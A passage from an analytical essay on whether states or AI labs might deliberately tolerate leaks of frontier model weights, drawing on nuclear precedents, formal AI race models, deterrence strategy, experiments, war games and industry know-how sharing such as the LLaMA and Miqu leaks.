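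The Khan affair shows that a supplier can deny a transfer to the world for decades while the recipient knows who arranged it, but it is not an example of a recipient recognising an apparent accident as a gift. Khan's customers knew the transfer was deliberate because they negotiated with his network and paid it. If the Pakistani state did trade centrifuges for missiles, it got its return because both sides had agreed on one.

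The recipients also held proof of the transfers. When Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, it handed the Americans and the British drawings, instructions and centrifuge parts, some still in boxes from Khan's laboratory. A rival that knew a leak was deliberate could expose the owner in the same way, or threaten to, so an owner that made its generosity clearer would be easier to blackmail.

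### Locks on nuclear weapons

*Keep your enemies safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, describes how American officials let the Soviet Union learn about permissive action links in the early 1960s. These coded locks prevent people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The disclosure was closer to an announcement than a leak, since John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed the locks in a public speech at an arms control conference in December 1962. The United States had an obvious interest in the Soviet Union using such locks, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer could have hit an American city.

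The Americans therefore did not need Soviet gratitude. They benefited if the Soviet Union installed similar locks for its own reasons, and they had little to hide, since the idea of a lock did not make Soviet weapons more powerful.

A speech was enough because the basic idea was simple. Ding compared this episode with other American attempts, some of which failed, to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises Ding's finding that more complex safety technologies require close technical cooperation and considerable trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. People pass on much of the necessary know-how by working together rather than through documents.

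A deniable leak could achieve only so much for an AI lab, even when the aim is safety. A Chinese developer could learn from a leaked memo that a certain test catches dangerous behaviour. But if only people who have learned from the test's inventors can make it work, the developer would need to meet them, and nobody could pass off months of joint work as an accident.

### Influence without credit

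None of this matters if the owner cares only about the effect. A stolen model gives a rival the same abilities whether the rival is grateful, thinks the owner's security is poor, or suspects nothing. If someone in Washington thought the world would be safer with China six months behind instead of twelve, a leak could narrow the gap without China ever learning why it happened.

This is a good reply, and it means that a lab could tolerate weak security on purpose without a bargain with its rivals. But the lab would then give up what a bargain would require them to provide in return.

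| Aim of the leak | Must the rival know it was meant? | Can the owner still deny it? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the rival's gap | No | Yes |
| Spread a simple safety method | No | Yes, though publishing it would be easier |
| Spread a complex safety method | Yes, because experts have to meet | Only to people who don't know about the meetings |
| Earn a favour in return | It must think so with some confidence | Only if the rival has evidence that others lack |
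| Threaten to cut the rival off | Yes | Only if the threat stays private |
| Look generous to the world | The public must know too | No |

A rival that believes it outwitted an American lab will probably conclude that its spies are excellent and that American defences are poor. It may then spend more on spying and take greater risks, which would work against the owner's first aim of calming the rival by narrowing the gap.

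The secret would also mislead the owner's side. If only three US officials know that China has the model, the others will keep planning as if the United States were a year ahead, and may press China harder than they would if they knew. The three could correct this by circulating an intelligence estimate of what China can now do, without explaining how China gained the ability, but the estimate would prompt their colleagues to look for the leak.

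## Why a state might let its lead leak

A state that leaves a leak open without seeking credit for it must expect the leak itself to bring some benefit. The benefit most often proposed is a calmer race. If American and Chinese developers rush because each fears the other will build a very powerful AI first, both may skimp on the work needed to control it. Some people who worry about this have asked whether better security would make the developers rush more.

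### The case for letting rivals copy

Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, thought a race gets worse "if you are worried that your competitor has access to a potentially pivotal model" and can't check, because you can't steal it. He was replying to Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy. Habryka doubted Levin's claim that it was very important to prevent the theft of any model that could start a dash to superhuman AI, because several developers would otherwise feel enormous pressure to rush. Habryka's guess at the best outcome was "major nations being able to access competing models". He also thought that developers who expect their opponents to catch up almost at once would be less tempted to make "a mad sprint towards AGI", though he considered this a smaller benefit than being able to check.

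Habryka was tentative about all of this. He said he didn't know whether securing models against theft makes races better or worse, and he did not propose deliberately leaving models unguarded.

One forum writer argues that security makes winning more valuable to the secure state, which will keep its advantage for longer, and makes losing worse for everyone else, so both sides have more reason to race. The writer calls this effect plausible and doesn't claim that security is harmful overall. Peter Jordan's post *Hot Take* compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain a profit or a military advantage by training one, and only a philanthropist would pay for AGI. If theft were impossible, whoever built AGI first could dominate everyone else. Another writer suggests that two countries that leak enough to each other might reach an uneasy balance, in which neither gains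 a decisive lead and each can see roughly what the other is doing.

These arguments run together three ways in which a leak might calm a race.

| How the leak calms the race | What has to leak | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The prize shrinks | The winning model | The racers expect the theft when they decide how fast to go |
| Fear subsides | Knowledge of how far the other side has got | The truth is less alarming than the guess |
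| Nobody gains a monopoly of power | A model the thief can use, or the means to build one | The thief can use it before the leader's advantage becomes permanent |

A spy who copies a progress report may reduce fear without changing what the winner gains. An unexpected theft of the model may prevent a monopoly, but it can't have slowed the race, because everyone raced believing that the winner would keep the model.

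### How much theft shrinks the prize

Let *W* be the value to a state of having the most powerful AI to itself, and *L* the value to it of a rival having that AI instead. Without theft, the gain from winning over losing is *W* − *L*. Now let *q* be the chance that the loser steals the winner's model, and assume that a theft leaves both sides equal, with an outcome each values at *S*. The winner can expect (1 − *q*)*W* + *qS*, and the loser (1 − *q*)*L* + *qS*. Subtracting the second from the first removes *S* and leaves

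(1 − *q*)(*W* − *L*).

If *W* is 100 and *L* is −100, the gain from winning is 200 when theft is impossible (*q* = 0), 100 when *q* is 0.5, and 20 when *q* is 0.9.

This can change whether a state cuts its safety testing. Suppose cutting it would raise the state's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, and the state counts the extra risk of an accident as a loss of 10. Without theft, the added chance of winning is worth 20, so the state cuts the testing. Once *q* passes 0.5, that added chance is worth less than 10, and the state keeps the testing.

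The formula's main assumption is that theft is instant. If the winner needs two months to turn its model into a lasting advantage and the thief needs three to steal it and get it running, the theft comes too late, and *q* is effectively zero even if the theft is certain. The formula also assumes that the thief has as much computing power as the victim. If a theft removes only a fraction *k* of the winner's advantage, the gain from winning is (1 − *kq*)(*W* − *L*). With *k* at 0.2 and *q* at 0.9, the gain is 164, not much less than the 200 it would be without theft.

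Both racers also have to expect the theft. Harris and Harris thought most lab executives underestimate state espionage, and an executive who does will race as if the winner will keep the whole prize. The formula has only two players, so it leaves out misuse by anyone else who gets the model. Jordan concedes that the case for security is much stronger for people who mainly worry about such misuse.

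*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure on labs to race into a preference for earlier rewards, a disregard for harm that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. Theft weakens only the last of these, so even if it reduced the prize for winning to zero, labs would still have the other two reasons to hurry.

### Why investors pay for models they expect to lose

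Jordan noticed that his reasoning led to a false prediction. At today's level of security, several governments could steal an AGI as soon as a company had built one, so investors should refuse to fund its development. But OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit aim of building AGI. Jordan could not explain this, and found it just as odd that anyone invests in open-source models.

The most likely explanation is that investors care more about sales than about national advantage. A Chinese intelligence service that stole OpenAI's best model could not easily sell it to American banks and hospitals, so the United States might lose its strategic lead while OpenAI kept most of its customers.

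Even open competition has not driven customers away from closed models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that after R1's release, use of both open and closed models rose and demand for computing power did not fall. It also warns that the American labs' protection from competition "is not guaranteed". Open models already match closed ones on several valuable tasks at much lower prices, and some American firms have moved work to Chinese models. Investors may therefore come to fear copying, but they will probably worry more about cheap rivals on the open market than about secret theft by a government.

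The idea that theft slows the race by making victory less valuable has a serious problem. Companies set most of the pace of American AI development, and their nearest competitors are other American companies. If China steals the winning model, the US government gains less from winning, but a company competing with its American rivals for customers still has nearly as much reason to hurry.

### What the leader loses

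Levin answered Habryka with an example. Country X has a model that can automate 90% of AI research. Working at full speed, X needs about four months to build a much better model and four more to reach something close to superintelligence. Country Y has stolen the first model but has only a fifth of X's computing power, so each step takes it about 20 months. Without the theft, Y would have needed another 12 to 24 months to build a model equivalent to the stolen one.

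X is unsure how fast Y can go and is terrified of losing, so it plans for Y's fastest plausible progress, which Levin puts at 5 months after the theft. Without the theft, X could have counted on 17 months, enough to devote more than half of its computing power to safety and still have time to negotiate with Y. Now it might lose even at full speed, because its own plan takes 8 months.

Levin's ranges are not fully consistent, because he gives 5 to 80 months as X's estimate for *each* of Y's two steps and then uses the same range for both steps together. If each step takes Y at least 5 months, X has at least 10 months after a theft and 22 without one. The theft still shortens X's safe margin by a year, but X could finish its eight-month plan with two months to spare. It would be under great pressure without having to expect defeat.

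The example also shows that X needs to see Y's progress. Levin's central estimate is that Y takes 40 months, five times as long as X, but X is frightened by the wide range around that estimate. A good look at Y's progress would narrow the range. If Y steals from X, Y learns where X stands, but X learns nothing about how much use Y is making of what it took. Habryka's hope that nations could check on each other therefore requires leaks in both directions.

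Habryka had compared checking a rival's models to counting its warheads. If two evenly matched countries can't count each other's weapons, each may see a 30% chance that the other is far ahead and build more to be safe. Levin replied that counting warheads doesn't give you any, and that an AI that can do research helps build its successor, while owning more warheads does little to help you build the next ones. Habryka agreed this was an important argument against letting models spread. He still suspected that computing power would matter more than the weights, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons than Levin suggested.

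### A theft followed by a lockdown

Another participant in the exchange thought a lab would probably get extreme security eventually, so the question was when. In their scenario, an American lab with weak security builds a model that speeds up AI research tenfold, and China immediately steals it. The US government then imposes extreme security on the lab. China now has a research tool as good as America's, the United States has lost much of its lead, and neither side can see or copy what the other builds next, so the United States races to stay ahead. If the strong security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position.

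The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) helps show why this order of events is so bad. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

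When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's level of safety, *s*, depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake, the second team has to set its own safety at least Δ lower, so its AI works with probability *s* − Δ at best. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two options are equally good for the second team when *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader took more precautions than that, the second team would cut its own and overtake, so the leader's safety settles at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

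A leak can change both numbers. Theft during the race reduces the lead, which makes the leader less safe. If competitors expect somebody to copy the *winning* model, less depends on who wins, which works roughly like lower enmity and makes the leader safer. In the following invented figures, each effect is assumed to halve the number it acts on.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
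|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong security throughout | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| No theft yet, but both sides expect the winning model to leak | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Theft now, and both sides expect more | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Theft now, then a lockdown | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

In this example, continuous leaking is no safer than strong security because its two effects cancel out. The safest case is the odd one where thieves take nothing until somebody has won. The lockdown is the most dangerous because it restores the full prize after theft has already shortened the lead.

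Habryka thought a lockdown unlikely. He expected labs to fail to protect a model's weights from a determined state even if they tried hard, because success would be an unprecedented achievement in computer security. If he is right, his case for the calming effect of leaks is stronger, because nobody could ever restore the full prize for winning the race. But the SL5 Task Force is working to give labs that level of protection by 2028 or 2029, and a government that discovered a major theft would have strong reason to speed up the work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy. A state that tolerates leaks now to calm the race is betting that no later government will stop them.

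### Whether it helps to see the rival

Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous. Their formulas show how much the danger depends on enmity, for example when there are two teams and the range of capability equals the advantage a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk at enmity 1 | Disaster risk at enmity 0.5 |
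|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Total ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't be tempted by a close finish. But labs have a fair idea of their own capability, so the effect of spying is the difference between the last two rows. In this case, spying doesn't change the danger between bitter enemies, and it reduces the danger between milder rivals.

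In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that states that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. Overall, they found public knowledge of capabilities less risky than private knowledge unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead greatly improves the odds of victory. That exception is a problem for people who want rivals to see each other's AI, because many of them fear AI on the grounds that they think a small lead could decide the race.

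Knowledge about a rival can be more useful when a race plays out over time. In the models above, each side makes one choice and can't respond to the other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can advance for as long as they like or stop for good at any moment. The risk of disaster rises as the technology improves. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race always ends by a definite point, provided that the risk eventually outweighs the profit from going further. A firm is willing to stop there because it knows its rival will see this and stop too. If news of a stop travels slowly, both firms may go on for ever, and disaster becomes certain.

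This model fits what the companies' leaders say they want. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Spies who could quickly confirm that a competitor had stopped would make such an agreement easier to reach.

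But Fudenberg and Koh also found that better information can do harm when each side is only moderately confident that the other is rational. If a firm will soon learn that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to go first, and when both wait, neither stops. Even faster information solves this problem. A leak that gives each side a better but still delayed view of the other could therefore make an early stop less likely.

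Theft is also a poor way to learn that a rival has stopped. When somebody suggested that labs could give rivals limited access to their models instead of letting them steal, Habryka objected that it is very hard to know whether you are seeing the other side's *most powerful* model. The same objection applies to theft. Stolen weights show that the rival had at least that model on the day they were taken, but the rival may have a better one elsewhere.

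### What *Superintelligence Strategy* says about spying

Visibility serves a different purpose in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project to stop the rival from building an AI that could dominate it, or from losing control of one. Since every state knows this, each should be deterred from trying to build such an AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

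The threat works only if states can find out what their rivals are building. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore list espionage, agreed verification and the ability to sabotage among the things that make the standoff more stable. They also want states to be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers, so that nobody attacks the wrong one. To make this possible without relying on spying alone, they recommend inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets.

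Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states reach understandings against fortifying huge data centres, similar to the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which kept the superpowers vulnerable to each other. This is the closest any of these authors comes to recommending that states deliberately leave themselves exposed.

But they want exposure to sabotage, and they treat the theft of models quite differently. Their example of an escalation ladder puts spying on a developer's staff, devices and buildings at the bottom. Stealing model weights is one level higher, above the threshold for covert sabotage and beside secret attacks on training runs. Their strategy also calls for tighter information security to keep the weights of the most advanced models from terrorists and small hostile states. Like Baker's argument about treaties, it favours tolerating spies who report on American progress but not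 those who steal the model.

Deterrence of this kind may also be unstable. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that mutual hacking makes the system more fragile, and that the mistrust behind it prevents the credible verification that would make spying less necessary. The "uneasy balance" between two countries leaking to each other depends on each seeing the other's intrusions as attempts to stay informed, but the same intrusion could be the first step of an attack.

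### When a closer race is safer

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead is always more dangerous when capabilities are public. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, reaches a less gloomy result because its states can wait and learn. Each state's knowledge of a risky technology grows randomly over time, and in each period the state decides whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. In one illustration, a state has an 11% chance of causing a disaster each time it deploys the most powerful version it can build, but only a 1% chance if it deploys a version one step below that.

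A laggard that hates the thought of losing, and has a reasonable chance of winning with the technology it already has, will gamble on deploying the most powerful version. If it caught up with the leader, it could deploy something equally powerful at lower risk, and would usually prefer that. In this case, closing the gap makes the world safer. But a laggard that minds losing less, or whose technology is too poor to win with, deploys nothing until it catches up, so closing the gap adds a second dangerous competitor to the race.

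The first description seems to fit China, which has capable laboratories and a tense relationship with the United States. That would be the best formal argument for letting America's lead leak, but it applies poorly to stolen weights. In the model, a state with more knowledge can deploy the same power at less risk because it understands the technology better. A thief who copies a file of weights gets the power without most of the understanding.

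Stafford and colleagues briefly discuss a world in which great powers can no longer keep secrets. They expect hostile states to take fewer risks when they are level than when one is behind. But they also expect openness to make harmless laggards capable, bring more states into the race, and tempt anyone with a brief advantage to exploit it before it leaks. They warn against reading their results as advice to shrink or widen gaps, and think reducing enmity between states may be more effective.

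### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they are behind. They recruited participants online, paired them as competing companies, and analysed the choices of 338. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, but a winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

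Neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions came true. Players facing a maximum risk of 60% chose Unsafe about as often as players facing 90%, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. After both players chose Safe in a round, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis controlled for the player's first move, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it didn't. The pattern disappeared among players who had just chosen Unsafe.

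Even if the effect is real, it does little to strengthen the case for leaks. Narrowing the gap should make the follower more careful, but the leader less so. In the statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han used, each step gained or lost changes caution by the same amount for leader and follower, so the leader loses about as much caution as the follower gains.

A stronger finding was that players tended to choose Unsafe after seeing their opponent do so. Players could see each other's moves, score and position throughout, and they still took risks often. The experiment had no group of players who couldn't see each other, so it can't show whether visibility helped, but it does show that people who watch a rival cut corners may do the same. A setback in this game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A disaster that ruined both players might have made them more careful,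 or made them feel that their own caution was pointless.

### Parity and its accidents

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that theft prevents a monopoly. They suspect that dominating the world would take a large lead over competitors, not just a slightly better AI. With today's security, a capable state can always shorten such a lead by stealing the model, provided it has the skill to use and improve it. Soviet spies set a precedent when they helped Moscow end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this point to persuade governments that a race isn't worth winning. They don't conclude that any state should allow theft, and their argument doesn't require it to, since they expect theft to remain possible anyway.

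Preventing a monopoly also increases the risk that someone loses control of an advanced AI, which a theory based only on power would leave out. If each project that runs a very advanced AI independently has a 10% chance of losing control of it, adding a second project raises the risk of disaster from 10% to 19%. A thief may also be more careless than the victim because it has had less time to study the model.

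Something like this happened repeatedly in *Intelligence Rising*, a war game in which teams play governments and companies racing towards very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects what three facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024. The theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI together on the last turn. Each then rolled dice to see whether its AI was safe, and the story ended badly if any roll failed.

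In these games, when a team with strong hackers stole the leading team's work in the final turn, the race changed at once and often became unstable, though sometimes the two sides began to negotiate. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The facilitators recalled no game in which a team delayed deployment because of an immediate safety worry, even though they nearly always offered that choice.

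These are recollections, and the facilitators had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also gave teams points for hacking ability and let them win by gaining a decisive advantage in it, so it isn't surprising that players hacked each other. The games are better evidence of how confusing a late theft can be for those involved than of how likely it is.

### Who would gain from choosing it

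The leader has the power to leave its leak open, but it has less to gain from the leak than the laggard does. As before, winning is worth 100 and losing −100. Parity is worth 0 to each side, and a disaster −1,000. The leader has an 80% chance of winning, and without leaks the race has a 10% chance of disaster. If the leader won, its model would leak with a probability of 90%, bringing the two sides to parity. If the laggard won, it would keep its own model secure. The leak therefore removes most of the value of winning for the leader but does nothing to soften a loss. Under these assumptions, the leader gains only if the leak cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to below about 3.4%, whereas the laggard gains even if the leak raises that chance to about 16%.

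This result depends heavily on how much the leader values parity. If it values an equal outcome at 50 instead of 0, it only needs the chance of disaster to fall from 10% to about 6.8%. A government might value parity that much if it feared what its own side would do with a monopoly, or cared much more about avoiding a disaster than about beating China. But a government with those priorities has better options than a leak. It can invite inspectors, let outside evaluators report on its labs' progress, or offer its rival knowledge on conditions. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology, whereas a rival that steals the same discoveries makes no such commitment.

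Secrecy causes a further problem, because the prospect of theft weakens the incentive to race only for companies that expect it. If officials in Washington secretly decide to let the next model leak, the companies building it will race just as they would have otherwise. To slow the companies down, the officials would have to let them know that the model will probably not stay theirs. The companies would then have a strong reason to improve their security, or to ask Congress why the government wasn't helping.

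Leaks would be most likely to calm a race if they ran both ways, lasted until the race ended, and revealed more about each side's progress than about how to match it. A leading state could reasonably tolerate some spying under those conditions, because a rival that knows America has not yet automated its research has less reason to panic. It is much harder to justify letting the rival take the model itself. That would make sense only if the rival were hostile and capable enough to gamble while behind but would become careful once it had the stolen model, and if the leader were confident enough in that prediction to give up most of its lead.

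## Why a firm might let its secrets leak

A company can have a reason to guard its secrets badly without any theory about arms races. Better security slows down its own researchers, while much of the harm from a theft falls on other people.

### The cost of going first

The 10% slowdown that Aschenbrenner discusses in *Situational Awareness* comes to about five weeks of lost progress a year. For a lab whose closest competitor is a few months behind, that is a large part of its lead.

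An example with invented numbers shows why labs might refuse to adopt strong security. Suppose it cuts the chance of a serious theft this year from 50% to 20%, and a theft would cost the lab $200 million in lost business and everyone else $2 billion. The security is then worth $60 million to the lab and $600 million to everyone else, but it slows the lab's work. If the lab slows down alone, it loses $150 million as customers move to faster competitors, so it refuses. If all the labs slow down together, customers have few faster alternatives, and the cost to each lab might fall to $40 million. Each lab would then accept out of self-interest alone.

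Each lab would prefer that only the others slow down, so a voluntary agreement would be fragile. And if the shared slowdown cost each lab $80 million, the labs would refuse it even as a group, although the security would be worth far more than that to the country. The government would then have to require it or help pay for it.

None of these labs wants China to have its model, and each would take perfect security if it had no drawbacks. So this explanation predicts, at most, that labs tolerate leaks. A lab's response to a shared security rule could show whether it tolerates leaks or wants them. A lab held back only by competition should welcome a manageable rule that also binds its competitors, while a lab that wanted the leak would resist even a light one. The security chiefs of Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft standard, which is consistent with being held back only by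 competition, though helping to write an optional standard commits a company to very little.

Aschenbrenner also gives labs a selfish reason to improve security early. He expects the US government to demand a security crackdown eventually, and thinks that building all the protections in an emergency would slow labs much more than adding them gradually. He is probably right, but a lab that fears losing its customers this year may not worry much about a crackdown several years away.

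### Leaks that paid

Firms in other industries have sometimes gained from letting people take their products. In 1998 Bill Gates said at the University of Washington that people in China didn't pay for software but would someday. ITPro's *A question of piracy* quotes him as saying that as long as they were going to steal it, "we want them to steal ours". According to a news report that Techrights (2025) reproduces, he added that the users would get "sort of addicted" and that Microsoft would work out how to collect from them in the next decade.

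Conner and Rumelt's *Software Piracy* (1991) explains how a company can profit from letting people copy its software. Learning and customising a new program takes effort, so a program that many people already use is worth more to the next buyer. Suppose a company sells 400 copies at $100 each. If it stops protecting the program, 50 of those customers make copies instead of paying, and so do 600 people who would never have paid. The company loses $5,000 unless the copying leads to new sales. If 100 more offices buy the program because new staff already know it, the company takes in another $10,000, for a net gain of $5,000.

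Microsoft had another reason to tolerate piracy, because many Chinese users would otherwise have used Linux, a free operating system that the Chinese government supported. In 2007 Gates said it was easier for Windows to compete with Linux when there was piracy, according to Fortune (2018). But Microsoft still had a serious piracy problem in China years later, and eventually offered free Windows 10 upgrades even to people running bootleg copies. So tolerating piracy may have kept users away from Linux, but there is less evidence that it turned them into paying customers.

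Gates's remarks are about as close as a technology company comes to admitting that it preferred some leakage to none. But the people copying Windows were users, not rivals studying it to build a better operating system.

American steelmakers have shared secrets with direct competitors. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at ten minimills, which make steel from scrap, and all ten said their firms traded unpublished know-how. Some trained a competitor's workers at no charge. The firms kept no exact accounts but expected favours in return, and a firm that closed its plant to a competitor could expect the competitor to do the same. Top managers knew of the trading and approved.

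Von Hippel modelled this with two firms that each start with one useful secret. Let *R* be what a secret earns a firm when the other firm has it too, and Δ*R* the extra it earns when the other firm doesn't. The first firm's earnings are then:

| | Other firm shares | Other firm keeps its secret |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm shares** | 2*R* | *R* |
| **First firm keeps its secret** | 2*R* + Δ*R* | *R* + Δ*R* |

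If both firms share, each earns 2*R*. If neither does, each earns *R* + Δ*R*. Sharing is better for both only if *R* is greater than Δ*R*, meaning that having a secret is worth more than the extra benefit of being the only firm to have it. Even then, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, so the trade lasts only between firms that expect to need each other again.

Von Hippel thought most know-how met this condition because a competent engineer could work it out independently, given time and money. Aerospace engineers told him they swapped know-how freely until a big government contract came up, stopped while their firms were competing for it, and resumed after the award. Near the deadline, rivals had no time to work out the know-how themselves, so exclusive knowledge was worth much more.

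Firms can also make mistakes about what to share. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton because only it could roll a certain shape. That ended when its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, which made the sales department furious.

Software companies have shared more openly. Joachim Henkel's *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (2006) drew on a survey of 268 people who developed embedded Linux, versions of Linux that run inside devices such as network equipment. On average, firms published about half the code they had written and protected the rest. In return for the published code, other firms helped them with development.

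In Henkel and Tins's *Munich/MIT Survey* (2004), 63% of respondents at specialist software companies said their firm revealed code because other developers fixed its bugs and published the fixes. Slightly more, 66%, said the software licence required it, so not all of the sharing was voluntary. The firms were also selective. About 70% of these respondents called the code their firm revealed generic, and 55% said the risk of helping competitors was an important reason to keep other code secret. The participants had volunteered through Linux websites and mailing lists, so they may have been keener on sharing than most developers.

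### Leaked models at Meta and Mistral

In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that somebody soon posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and that copies spread across the internet. Meta said it would keep releasing its AI tools to approved researchers (Nellis, 2023, *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*).

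Meta could stay calm because it made its money from advertising and wasn't selling access to LLaMA. In von Hippel's terms, Δ*R* was small. Meta also stood to benefit from outsiders' work, as the embedded Linux firms did, because researchers who improved a model often published what they had done. Stanford researchers, for example, soon announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA they had trained to follow instructions.

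But a leak is a worse way to get this help than an open release. The Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed them with Meta, and *Runaway LLaMA* remarked that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors used the leaked copy. Meta later chose to publish its models, so it evidently came to see advantages in having outsiders use them, but that doesn't mean it wanted the first leak. It had accepted a risk that somebody would pass the file on when it sent it to many people outside the company.

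The French company Mistral was even more relaxed in January 2024, when one of its models appeared online under the name Miqu. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, wrote that an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer had leaked an old model, and hinted that Mistral had made good progress since. On the page where the file was posted, he only suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral. The company had built the model on Llama 2, which Meta had released, so it had little exclusive value to lose. The attention may even have helped Mistral, a young company that wanted to be better known.

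An owner's response to a leak is usually good evidence of whether it wanted the leak, but it is weaker evidence in these two cases. Once thousands of people had the files, nobody could get them back, so an angry response would have gained either company little, whether or not it had wanted the leak.

### Shop talk and paid answers

Aschenbrenner complained that AI researchers give away secrets at San Francisco parties. Some of that talk may be the kind of trading von Hippel found among steelmakers. If another lab would discover a training trick within weeks anyway, a researcher loses little by mentioning it and may learn something useful in return. Managers who know this might allow these conversations because they want to hear what other labs are doing.

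The lab would then be knowingly letting secrets reach an American competitor in exchange for the competitor's own, but it would have made no such trade with China. Von Hippel's interviewees knew they couldn't control where their information went next, and a researcher talking at a party can't control it either. If a listener later joins a Chinese company, the leak to China is a side effect the lab risked for the sake of the trade.

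Researchers also have their own interests. Von Hippel suggested that an engineer looking for a better job might help colleagues at other firms without betraying anything vital, since nobody wants to hire someone who gives away an employer's secrets. That restraint depends on the next employer caring about loyalty. Aschenbrenner worried that a Chinese lab might offer somebody $100 million for the secrets in their head.

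Paid access to a model resembles tolerated piracy in that the lab knows some of the users shouldn't have access. But a company that distils a model uses the answers to build a substitute, so it relies on the original less as the substitute improves, rather than getting addicted to it. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so it has no obvious way to collect from Chinese users later.

The fees that distillers pay also give a lab little reason to tolerate distillation. Even if the three Chinese companies that Anthropic named had paid ten cents for each of their 16 million exchanges, they would have spent only $1.6 million, a small fraction of what it costs to train a frontier model.

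### When a lab's value lies in its lead

Von Hippel's model assumes that the two firms' secrets are equally valuable, but a frontier lab usually knows more than the rival copying it. Suppose the leader's secret earns each firm 10 if both have it, and earns the leader another 30 if only the leader has it. The follower's secret also earns each firm 10 if both have it, but earns the follower only 2 more if the follower alone has it. If they trade, each firm earns 20. If they don't, the leader earns 40 and the follower 12, so the leader should refuse a trade that the follower would want.

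Von Hippel found one steelmaker, Quanex, that behaved like this leader. He added it to his study because other firms had told him it was unusual. Quanex said it didn't trade know-how because it had nothing to learn from its rivals, though some of them disagreed. It allowed no plant visits and believed this protected its know-how. The financial trading firms that Aschenbrenner admired have an even stronger reason for secrecy, because their strategies may be worth almost nothing once a competitor knows them.

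A frontier lab therefore loses little if rivals get an old model, a generic software tool or a trick that others will soon find. It has little commercial reason to be lax about the weights of an unreleased model or the methods behind it. That difference should grow as the labs get closer to automating their own research, for the same reason that aerospace engineers stop talking to rivals when a contract is at stake. If a leading lab still guards its newest weights badly, it is much more likely to be saving time and money than trying to profit from their theft.

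This could change for a lab that fell behind. It might gain more from becoming popular than from keeping its model to itself, and would have less to lose if a stronger competitor saw how the model worked. But it could publish the model and get the credit, users and bug fixes without relying on theft.

### What a firm can't offer a rival state

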